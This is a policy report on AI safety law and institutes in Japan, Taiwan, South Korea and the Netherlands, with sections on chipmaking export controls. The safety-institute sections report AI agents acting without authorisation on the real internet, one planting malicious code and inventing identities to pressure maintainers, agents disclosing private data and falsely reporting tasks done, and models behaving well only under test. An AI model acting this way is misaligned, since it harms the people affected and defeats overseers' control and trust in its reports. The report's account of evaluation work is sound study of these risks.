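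Japan's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November, and the government intends to submit it to the Diet. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the duty to prevent cyberattacks was apparently written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports proposed fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. The maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's but still trivial for a large lab. Prison terms might matter more to a lab's employees in Tokyo, though they would be hard to enforce against managers in California.

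Japan still intends to promote AI. The working group wrote that it would be inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such. The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make AI easier to use, according to Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). A separate council on regulatory reform is looking for rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. If both efforts succeed, Japan will have looser rules for most users of AI and stricter ones for a handful of developers.

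### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The official text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026), has 20 articles, most of which place duties on the government. When the government promotes AI, it must follow seven principles:

- sustainable development and well-being
- human autonomy
- privacy and data governance
- cybersecurity and safety
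- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability

The National Science and Technology Council is the lead authority, but each ministry or regulator remains responsible for AI in its own field. If rules on AI conflict with other rules, officials must give priority to new technologies and services, as long as they respect the seven principles.

Taiwan's Act places no obligations on the private sector, according to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*, a guide from the law firm White & Case. The closest it comes is a provision on warnings for high-risk products, which has no effect until a regulator, in consultation with the Ministry of Digital Affairs, classifies a product as high-risk. The government must also settle who is liable for harm from high-risk AI and how victims can get compensation. The liability and compensation rule does not cover research and development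 before a system is in use, unless the developer tests it in a real environment. The EU's exemption for research leaves a similar gap.

The digital ministry published the main follow-up, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July. This risk classification framework explains how regulators should write rules for their own sectors, and it excludes military AI. A regulator first lists how the businesses it supervises use AI, then checks each use against a table of 20 risks. These include cyberattacks, models with dangerous abilities such as deception, agents that gain access to systems without permission, and competition that leads companies and countries to release poorly tested systems.

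The regulator then classifies the use as high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. At this stage the regulator must ignore existing safeguards, so a company's promise to be careful does not change the classification. It considers safeguards only in the last step, when it decides whether current rules are enough. If they are not, it can ask businesses for documents, require review or an outside audit before a system goes into use, or restrict or ban the use under other laws. It must also weigh what society would lose by not using AI.

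The framework does not currently bind AI applications outside government, as Tseng and Cheng explain in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. It will affect companies only through the rules that regulators write. Some sector initiatives and draft laws already exist, according to Li and Hsiung, but the Act gives the government two years, until January 2028, to adapt its rules. The digital ministry's human rights assessment, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, likewise leaves concrete measures to each authority. It notes that existing laws, such as those on personal data and employment, still apply to the use of AI.

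The Act also created a national AI strategy committee under the premier, which must meet at least once a year and hold an extra meeting in an emergency. Its first meeting, on 23 June 2026, was mostly about industrial strategy. According to 三立新聞網's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」* (2026), Premier Cho Jung-tai made "sovereign AI" the goal and wanted Taiwan to become known for good uses of AI as well as for manufacturing. The mayors of Taipei and Taichung, both members, were absent (陳, *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, 2026).

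Taiwan also presents its law as a contribution to global AI safety. In September the deputy digital minister said in New York that Taiwan could offer democratic experience with AI as well as chips and servers. Despite its chip industry, Taiwan has no seat at UN meetings on AI governance. The deputy minister called its exclusion from the United Nations a great loss for AI safety, according to 謝 (2026), in *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲共塑「AI 向善」未來*. The ministry had released its risk framework during one such meeting in Geneva, as Tseng notes in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*.

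### A worked example: a model that helps with cyberattacks

Suppose a California lab sells access to a model in Japan and Taiwan. Security researchers discover that users can get it to find flaws in hospital software and write working attack code by claiming to be testing their own systems. Nobody has reported an attack yet. The table shows what officials could do about the lab.

| | Japan today | Japan under the proposed bill | Taiwan today |
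|---|---|---|---|
| What could officials demand? | Nothing enforceable; they can request information and advise a fix | Safety measures and information, then a fix by order | Nothing from the lab under the AI Basic Act |
| Who would deal with the lab? | Cabinet Office | The national government | No regulator has clear responsibility |
| What if the lab refused? | Publicity and further requests | Penalties for withholding a report or disobeying an order | No penalty under the Act; other laws may apply |

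In Japan, the lab could argue that Article 16 does not yet cover the case because nobody's rights have been infringed. Officials could reply that the article also lets them collect information on AI trends. The lab could decline either way, so the dispute would hardly matter in practice. The government could still warn hospitals, have its safety institute examine the model and stop using the model in its own offices. It designed GENAI to let it choose between models without depending heavily on any one company.

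The proposed bill would settle this dispute. Under the working group's outline, the government could demand information when serious harm has occurred or is likely, so it would not have to wait for an attack. Whether it could use this power would depend largely on whether the model met the capability standard, which the group has not yet defined.

Taiwan would have difficulty because its system starts from how people use AI in a particular sector. The health ministry could classify the use of this model in hospitals as high-risk. It could ask hospitals for documents, require them to review the model before using it or, if another law allowed it, forbid them to use it. None of this would stop criminals from using the model against a hospital. The digital ministry seems a more natural choice to deal with the lab, but the Act assigns it to write the risk framework and provide testing tools,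 not to supervise developers. The premier could call an emergency meeting of the strategy committee, which could coordinate a response but could not compel the lab to do anything.

### Arguments for and against voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules can argue that they are quick to update. Japan replaced its national plan within seven months, less time than South Korea's ministry has needed to finish the notice on its main safety duty. Guidance is also easy to correct. Taiwan's digital ministry can add a new danger to its list of 20 risks without asking the legislature, which is useful when officials cannot predict what the next model will do. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* presents the short Act as an attempt to balance innovation with the protection of rights.

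Japan and Taiwan also train few models near the frontier. Strict rules could burden local start-ups while adding little to the duties American labs already have in California and the EU. Japan's working group partly accepted this argument. It divided AI by capability and type of risk, and saw a strong need for binding rules only where highly capable models create certain severe risks. It would leave everything else to existing laws and guidelines.

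The argument that voluntary rules encourage cooperation is weaker. Companies may talk more openly to officials who cannot punish them, and labs have their own reasons to fix embarrassing flaws. But when the EU's AI Office was not satisfied with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, it could send formal requests, while Japanese officials could only have asked again. Voluntary rules also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, since they spend time and reveal information while their rivals do neither.

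The lack of local frontier labs is one reason for stronger rules in Japan and Taiwan. A government with such labs at home can learn about their models from domestic companies and researchers, but Japan and Taiwan have to learn about most frontier models from companies abroad. This gives them a greater need for a legal right to information.

Members of Japan's working group worried that the rules would burden only Japanese companies if the government could not enforce them abroad. Their five-item outline does not include a local representative of the kind South Korea requires. Still, even a small fine would make a request for information harder to ignore, because a lab that refused would be openly breaking the law in a market of more than 120 million people.

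Taiwan would have less influence even with a similar law, since its market is about a fifth of that size. Neither country's AI law makes the supply of chips or materials depend on how safely a lab behaves. If the Diet passes the bill, Taiwan will be the only one of the four without enforceable safety duties for frontier developers. Its regulators could write such duties by January 2028, but the Act doesn't make any regulator responsible for general-purpose models.

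## Safety institutes and how they test foreign models

A government that cannot give orders to a foreign lab may still be able to test the lab's models. Japan and South Korea have safety institutes that do this, and both have agreements with leading American labs. Taiwan has a centre that tests AI products, while the Netherlands relies mainly on the EU's AI Office. The Asian bodies need a lab's permission to test its unreleased models.

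### How an institute gets a model and tests it

Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because an institute can download them without asking the developer. A closed model runs only on computers that the developer or its partners control, but once it is on sale, an institute can test it as any customer would, with its safeguards in place. To test it earlier, or without those safeguards, the institute needs the developer's help, which developers usually offer under a voluntary agreement.

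The lab can refuse to sign such an agreement, or sign and later withhold a particular model. It also decides how early testers start and how much they see. According to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), labs have usually given outsiders a finished model shortly before release, which leaves little time for major changes. Evaluators would also like to see checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training, to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Access to checkpoints matters more as models get better at recognising tests, since a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

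In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Neither company said who would get access, when, or to which systems. The evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive mentioned, METR and Redwood Research, are private American organisations, so the promise may not help foreign governments.

Once they have the model, the testers choose the tasks, the tools it can use and the number of attempts. To measure its full ability, they may also want to switch off the developer's safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Britain's AI Security Institute did so in July 2026, when it ran 122 cybersecurity tests with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in ten of those runs. One agent tried to slip malicious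 code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainers. A human reviewer spotted and rejected the code.

The British institute concluded that its own test design had contributed to the incident. An institute that uses deep access to remove a model's safeguards therefore has to be able to contain that model on its own.

After the tests, an institute can report its findings to the lab privately, so the lab can fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. The lab can ignore the findings, and it may also be able to stop the institute from publishing them, as it can in South Korea.

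A lab's home government can also restrict testing by foreign institutes. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, according to press reports cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic also limited British access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

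The US government had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is a close American ally with one of the world's most experienced institutes, yet its early access still depended on the White House. Japan and South Korea can hardly expect better protection from their own agreements.

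### The Japanese and South Korean institutes

Japan's institute opened in February 2024, after those of Britain and the United States. According to the institute's own overview, J-AISI (2026), twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part, and its secretariat is inside the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. Japan's AI Act came more than a year later and does not let the institute require anyone to hand over a model.

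This structure slows the institute down, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The participating bodies follow different rules on handling information, and decisions pass through several layers. Limits on civil servants' pay also make it hard to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body under the science ministry. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for such an institute, whose tasks include research on risks and testing methods. The ministry holds the powers to investigate companies and give them orders.

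The Japanese institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at the British institute and 60 at the American one. A presentation by the institute's director, 村上 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, quotes the prime minister's instruction of 19 December 2025 to aim for 200 people, "on a par with Britain". The quoted passage sets no deadline. The presentation also gives a nearer-term target of about 60, which would double the current staff.

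Budgets are harder to compare, partly because Japan spreads the work over several organisations. One of them, the research institute NICT, is developing a platform with the companies Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet to test AI systems continuously and automatically with tricky questions. They hope to have it running in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

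For its first two years, the Japanese institute mostly helped companies test their own systems. It published a guide to evaluation, last revised in July 2026 (AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026)), and a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released free software that puts both guides into practice. According to 村上's slides, the developers planned to reuse existing programs such as the British institute's Inspect.

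South Korea's institute tested models from the start but published very little about the results. In May 2026 it announced that it had tested 42 South Korean and foreign models in 16 months, but it listed only their names and the kinds of test. Almost the only published result was for Kanana, a model from the South Korean company Kakao. According to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이나연, 2026), people in the industry suspect that the institute didn't want to expose the gap between foreign models and those the government is paying South Korean companies to develop.

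The institute changed its policy in June 2026. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company objected, and might leave out a model's name if the company asked. The new policy is a clear improvement on a bare list, but it lets companies suppress the results the public would most want to see.

| | Japan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
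| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
| Home | Information-technology Promotion Agency | State research institute under the science ministry | Science and technology ministry |
| Main tools | Guides, free testing software, cyber tests | Korean-language test data, tests of AI agents | Tests before release, simulated networks, Inspect |
| Published results | Named models with scores | List of 42 models without scores; one detailed report with model names removed | Named models with scores |

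The British institute publishes details that outsiders can use. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on tasks that included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 steps.

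Tests that use the same tasks over several years can also reveal trends. UK AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government can use such a figure to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability now found only in closed models appears in models anyone can download.

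### Japan's cyber tests

In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's second Basic Plan gave the Japanese institute the new task of evaluating the cyber abilities of AI models and, more broadly, assessing frontier models that could threaten national security. The government also promised to set up ways for ministries to use the results in their rules and guidelines.

In October the institute published two evaluations of how well models write exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first, on 2 October, concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then the Chinese company Z.ai had released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which was reportedly much better at writing exploits. The institute tested it and published the results on 30 October, as described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

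Both evaluations used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each flaw, the model had one attempt of up to 300 turns. It had to submit its code to a grading tool, which ran it and awarded up to 16 points for how much control the code gained over the engine. Full marks meant an attacker could make the engine run any code.

GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool. The testers then changed three settings in their software. Two of the changes ensured that the model received its own earlier reasoning as it worked, and the third explicitly selected its reasoning mode. They reran both GLM models and got very different results:

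| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks at the highest level | Tasks at the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The new settings raised GLM-5.3's score almost fourteenfold. If the institute had published the first result, it would have told companies that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The testers made all three changes at once, so they could not tell which mattered most.

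Comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude is harder. The institute reported the same score for Claude Opus 4.8 as in its earlier evaluation and applied the new settings only to the GLM models. Anthropic had also released stronger models by then. The results are therefore better evidence of progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 than of a Chinese lead over American labs.

Other testers' scores for GLM-5.3 suggest that the corrected result is about right. Z.ai reported about 8.70 and CAISI about 9.8, but CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best. Extra attempts can raise a score considerably. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of solving it at least once in three attempts.

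Even the top scores do not prove that GLM-5.3 could break into a real browser. The institute ran V8 alone, without the sandbox that normally confines harmful code. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen solutions to them during training. But a real attacker could give an open-weight model better tools or more information than the testers did, so the institute warned against treating a low score as proof of safety.

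Japan can afford many more tests like this. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost $679 in usage fees, and the runs took about 74 hours. Skilled staff are harder to find than the money, and this test needed people who could notice that the first result was wrong and work out why.

The institute suggests that companies use such results when deciding which software flaws to repair first, though it has not tested whether this would improve their decisions. The models in the October evaluations were all publicly available already, so the institute did not need early access from any lab. Japan has not yet shown that it can test the newest American models for cyber risks before their release.

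### What the agreements with labs cover

South Korea reached agreements with all three leading American labs within three months in 2026. The science ministry signed the first, with Google DeepMind, in April, and the institute is using it to discuss safety frameworks and testing methods with the company. On 17 June the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The two plan to share methods for evaluating high-risk abilities and to use the institute's Korean-language data to test OpenAI's models for safety and factual errors.

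The ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic a day later. It covers misuse risks in Korean, red teaming of autonomous agents and fast sharing of information about cyber threats, including in finance, according to 김미정 (2026), in *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*. The deal followed talks in February between South Korea's deputy prime minister and Anthropic's chief executive.

As the ministry and the institute have described them, these agreements do not guarantee any of the following:

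- access to a model before its release
- a minimum period for testing
- tests without the developer's safeguards
- repairs or a delay if the institute finds a serious danger
- publication of the results

Some of these points may appear in confidential terms or come up in later talks. When OpenAI signed, the two sides still had to settle the details at a working-level meeting, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). For now, the agreements mainly give South Korea a regular channel to each lab and a role in developing tests.

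Japan has similar arrangements. Its institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, and IANS writes that OpenAI also has an agreement with Japan. The government evidently wants more than these agreements provide. iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports that in November 2026 it was planning to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities.

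The labs have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic opened its Seoul office the day before the ministry announced their agreement, and a good relationship with the regulator helps a company entering a market. Korean-language tests can also reveal problems that engineers in California would miss. The announced terms do not include memory chips. Britain has no comparable position in the chip supply chain, yet it got earlier and deeper access to frontier models than South Korea or Japan. This suggests labs care more about an institute's technical skill than its country's chips.

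### Taiwan and the Netherlands

Taiwan had no dedicated body to evaluate AI safety risks in May 2026, according to an opinion article in Taiwan News. Its closest equivalent is the AI Evaluation Center, which the digital ministry opened in December 2023 to test language models and other AI products. It differs from a safety institute mainly in its purpose, which is to help companies and buyers judge whether a product is reliable rather than to look for abilities that could cause a disaster.

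Taiwan's centre could still do some of that work. Japan's October tests needed no agreement with a developer, and the centre could run similar tests on any open-weight model. Testing unreleased American models would be harder, because the centre would have to negotiate access with each lab.

The Netherlands does not have a national safety institute like Japan's or South Korea's, but its data protection authority has tested foreign chatbots for particular problems. Before the Dutch election in October 2025, for example, it asked several chatbots for voting advice and found that they steered users towards two parties. This test needed only publicly available products and did not cover dangerous abilities such as writing exploits. For frontier models, the Netherlands depends on the EU's AI Office.

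The EU's AI Office can demand the access that Japan and South Korea must request, but the Dutch government has little control over which models the office evaluates. If Dutch officials wanted to know whether a new model threatened the country's ports or ASML's trade secrets, they would have to persuade the office to investigate or build their own expertise.

### The international network and its joint tests

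The institutes work together in a network that the United States started, which first met in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain has coordinated it since November 2025. The Netherlands takes part only through the EU. Taiwan is not a member, and its officials can read the network's published reports but have no vote on what it tests or how.

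In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, though 村上 dates the change to their February 2026 meeting in India. The new name drops the word "safety", as two leading members had already done with their own institutes. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

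The change has a practical advantage, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on how to measure it. It also narrows the network's role, since members can agree that a model scored 8 out of 16 and still disagree about whether it should be released.

By July 2025 the members had completed three joint testing exercises. Singapore led the second, which tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The other participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The group published the results in June 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

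The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers also assessed answers to check how reliable the automated judgments were.

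The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in another language, and an institute that tests only in English would miss this. The automated judge's reliability also varied. Without the human check, the teams could have mistaken the judge's errors for differences between the models' answers.

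The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the local culture, because a literal translation may describe a crime or a kind of personal data that makes no sense in that country. They also concluded that testers should try their instructions to the automated judge on difficult cases before relying on the judge, and that human reviewers need clearer guidelines so that people in different countries apply the same standard.

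Sample size is another limit. If the teams spread the prompts evenly, each language had only about 120 prompts per kind of harm. With a true failure rate of 10%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about five percentage points in either direction. The exercise was therefore more useful for finding problems with the method than for ranking languages by safety.

South Korea and Singapore later ran their own test of AI agents that handle sensitive data, and the South Korean institute published the detailed report in June 2026. The agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed private information while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at a task were not necessarily careful with data. Some agents also reported finishing a job when they had not used the tools it required. A company could use these findings to design better checks, but not to choose a safer product,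 because the report identifies the models only as A, B and C.

### Effects on models, releases and standards

Tests by government institutes have changed models in at least a few cases. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found in their safeguards. OpenAI said it repaired two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the American institute's report. Anthropic said one kind of attack led it to restructure part of its safeguards. The labs had reason to present the cooperation as a success, but both accounts describe specific repairs.

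It is not publicly known whether any test by the Japanese or South Korean institute has had a similar effect. South Korea's 42 tests may have led to private fixes, but outsiders cannot tell because of the country's secrecy. Japan's institute evaluated GLM-5.3 about two months after Z.ai published the weights, when they could no longer be recalled. The evaluation did revise the institute's conclusion from four weeks earlier, which should matter to Japanese companies that were reassured by the first one.

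Neither institute is known to have delayed a release. To do so, an institute would need early access to the model, a clear finding that it is dangerous and a lab willing to wait. The agreements provide for none of these, so any delay would be the lab's own decision. Japan's proposed bill might change this if it allowed the government to act on the institute's findings.

The institutes have had more success with shared methods. In February 2026 the network published a document on points of agreement and open questions in AI evaluation. One point of agreement is that every evaluation should have a clear purpose. The document is a modest start, and no lab has to follow it. Japan also helps draft international standards, including ISO/IEC 42007, on how to assess whether AI systems meet agreed requirements.

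The Japanese and South Korean safety institutes can add the most by testing models in their own languages. Their tests of exploit writing largely repeat work that the British and American institutes do with more people and earlier access, although the repetition can catch mistakes. Few foreign testers, however, can judge whether a model gives dangerous advice in natural Korean or misunderstands a Japanese legal term. If the labs use the two institutes' test data in their own checks before release, the institutes could influence even models they don't get to see early.

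## Export controls on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

The Netherlands and Japan have much more legal power over chipmaking machines than over AI models. Both have used export licences to keep advanced machines out of Chinese factories, usually after American pressure. The United States has rules that cover machines built abroad. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would apply those rules to Dutch and Japanese machines unless the two governments adopt American limits.

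### Why the rules single out certain machines

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. Engineers estimate it with this formula:

smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print equals k times the wavelength of its light, divided by the numerical aperture. The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the chipmaker's process. An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometre light and keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.27, it can print features of about 39 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, so with k at 0.32 it can print features of about 13 nanometres.

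Chipmakers can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. This takes more steps and ruins more chips, but China's SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way without EUV. The passes have to line up almost perfectly, and existing export rules use the alignment error, called "overlay", to separate more capable immersion machines from less capable ones.

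### Licensing in The Hague and Tokyo

ASML applies for export licences to the Central Import and Export Office, a branch of Dutch Customs that acts for the minister for foreign trade. An EU regulation lists goods that need a licence in every member state and lets each country add others for reasons of public security. The Netherlands added immersion DUV machines. Its rule covers all exports outside the EU, but officials judge each application by the buyer, the intended use and the risk that the machine will end up somewhere else, so they can refuse to license a machine for a factory in Shanghai even if they have approved the same model for Taiwan.

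Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issues export licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Exporters need an individual licence to sell listed chipmaking tools to China, but can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

Both systems also cover certain software and technical knowledge. A lithography machine needs years of updates, repairs and adjustment, so a government that has approved a sale can still restrict some of the help the buyer needs later.

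### From EUV to older DUV machines

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a customer in China. American officials lobbied against the sale. The licence expired in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

DUV controls came later. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese factories, which left Dutch and Japanese competitors free to take the business. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment in July. The Dutch controls took effect in September and covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less and some tools that deposit thin layers of material.

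A month later the United States claimed control over exports of two older ASML models if they contained any American parts, were going to a factory that made advanced chips, and were not controlled by the exporting country. In September 2024 the Netherlands added the two models to its own control list by raising the overlay limit to 2.4 nanometres. The Dutch government regained the decisions about these exports, but only by adopting a restriction that the United States wanted. The Netherlands added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025, and Japan also extended its list.

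In 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government wanted the controls to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons and military systems, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve the country's technological lead. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan wanted to prevent military use and was not targeting any particular country.

AI safety was not among these reasons. AI came up because advanced chips can run military AI systems. The controls may slow the training of Chinese frontier models by limiting chip supply, but no licence depends on how a developer tests a model or prevents its misuse.

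### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States. The manufacturer needs an American licence, even if the product never enters the United States, when two conditions are met. The product must come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does, and it must be going to a destination, buyer or use that the rule names. The American government used the rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

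Under a separate test, called *de minimis*, American law applies to most exports of a foreign product to China when controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the product's value. A €60 million machine with €6 million of such parts would fall below this limit, at 10%. If the limit were zero, a single controlled part worth €5,000 would bring the machine under American law.

ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so it could not easily remove all American content. It also depends on American software and engineers. If ASML ignored an American order, it could lose access to all three and face penalties in the United States.

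In December 2024 the United States issued a version of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. It exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption left most licensing decisions to the Dutch and Japanese governments, but American officials could withdraw it if they thought those governments' controls were too weak.

### An immersion machine bound for a Chinese factory

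Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy an ASML immersion machine with an overlay of 2 nanometres to make 28-nanometre car chips, which are well behind the frontier. The table compares the current rules with the draft MATCH Act of March 2026, assuming the Netherlands did not adopt the American limits.

| Stage | Dutch rules | American rules today | Draft MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the machine | Licence required; officials judge the case | Usually leave the decision to the Netherlands | American licence required; officials would refuse it |
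| Software update from Veldhoven | Licence required if the software is on the Dutch list | May apply if the update contains American software | Counts as servicing; officials would refuse it |
| Replacement part from San Diego | May apply if the part passes through the Netherlands | Apply directly, because the part is American | Officials would refuse it |
| Visit by an ASML engineer | Licence required for sharing listed technology | Restrict American citizens who help advanced factories | Counts as servicing; officials would refuse it |

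The Dutch government could approve the sale of a chipmaking machine to a foreign factory if it believed the factory would make only car chips. But the same machine can help print chips with much finer features in several passes, and the government cannot easily check how the factory uses it after delivery. Engineers who service the machine regularly can notice a change in production. If the machine is being misused, the supplier can withhold repairs, which can eventually make it much less productive.

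If the buyer chose a machine from Japan's Nikon, the application would go to the trade ministry in Tokyo, which would check the machine against its own technical limits. Japan and the Netherlands might therefore treat similar machines differently. This would not matter under the MATCH draft, which covers all immersion machines regardless of overlay.

### What the MATCH Act would require

A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dated 27 March, would ban certain tools throughout China and impose a stricter ban on named companies. Its "countries of concern" also include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

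The ban on tools would cover equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. American officials would draw up the list, which would have to include all immersion DUV machines, some tools for etching and for depositing metal, and any tool that already needs an American licence for every destination in a country of concern. Under a "policy of denial", officials would normally refuse a licence. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China when the bill becomes law, including those of Samsung and SK hynix, would be exempt as long as they remained foreign-owned.

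The stricter ban applies to "covered facilities". These include advanced-chip factories in countries of concern, the facilities of Chinese toolmakers, and any factory that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC own or have ever owned. For these customers, the restriction would extend beyond lithography to almost any item subject to American law.

The draft defines that reach to include foreign products that have any controlled American content or contain a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Since nearly every modern machine contains chips, a toolmaker could hardly avoid the controls by replacing its American parts.

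It also covers companies that have a joint venture, research agreement or similar arrangement with one of the named firms. Read literally, this could affect factories that have little to do with advanced chips. American officials would have to decide how strictly to apply it.

The definition of "servicing" covers installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates and troubleshooting, whether remote or on site. Without servicing, a tool gradually becomes less accurate and breaks down more often, so the ban would also affect machines that Chinese companies bought legally years ago.

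### What happens after 150 days

The bill gives allies time to write matching rules. American officials would have 60 days to list the tools and factories, and would have to start talks with allied governments at once. After 150 days, they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had adopted the controls, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, for example, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

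If a country did not comply, the United States would control the exports itself. It could claim authority over the finished machines or forbid the use of essential American components in machines for China. The second method would work even if a foreign court rejected the claim of authority, because ASML would still need the components.

American officials could lift these controls once an ally had adopted its own. If the ally later weakened them, the officials would have 60 days to restore the American controls. Allied governments could therefore write and administer their own rules, but only if the resulting controls were at least as strict as the American ones. The act would expire after five years.

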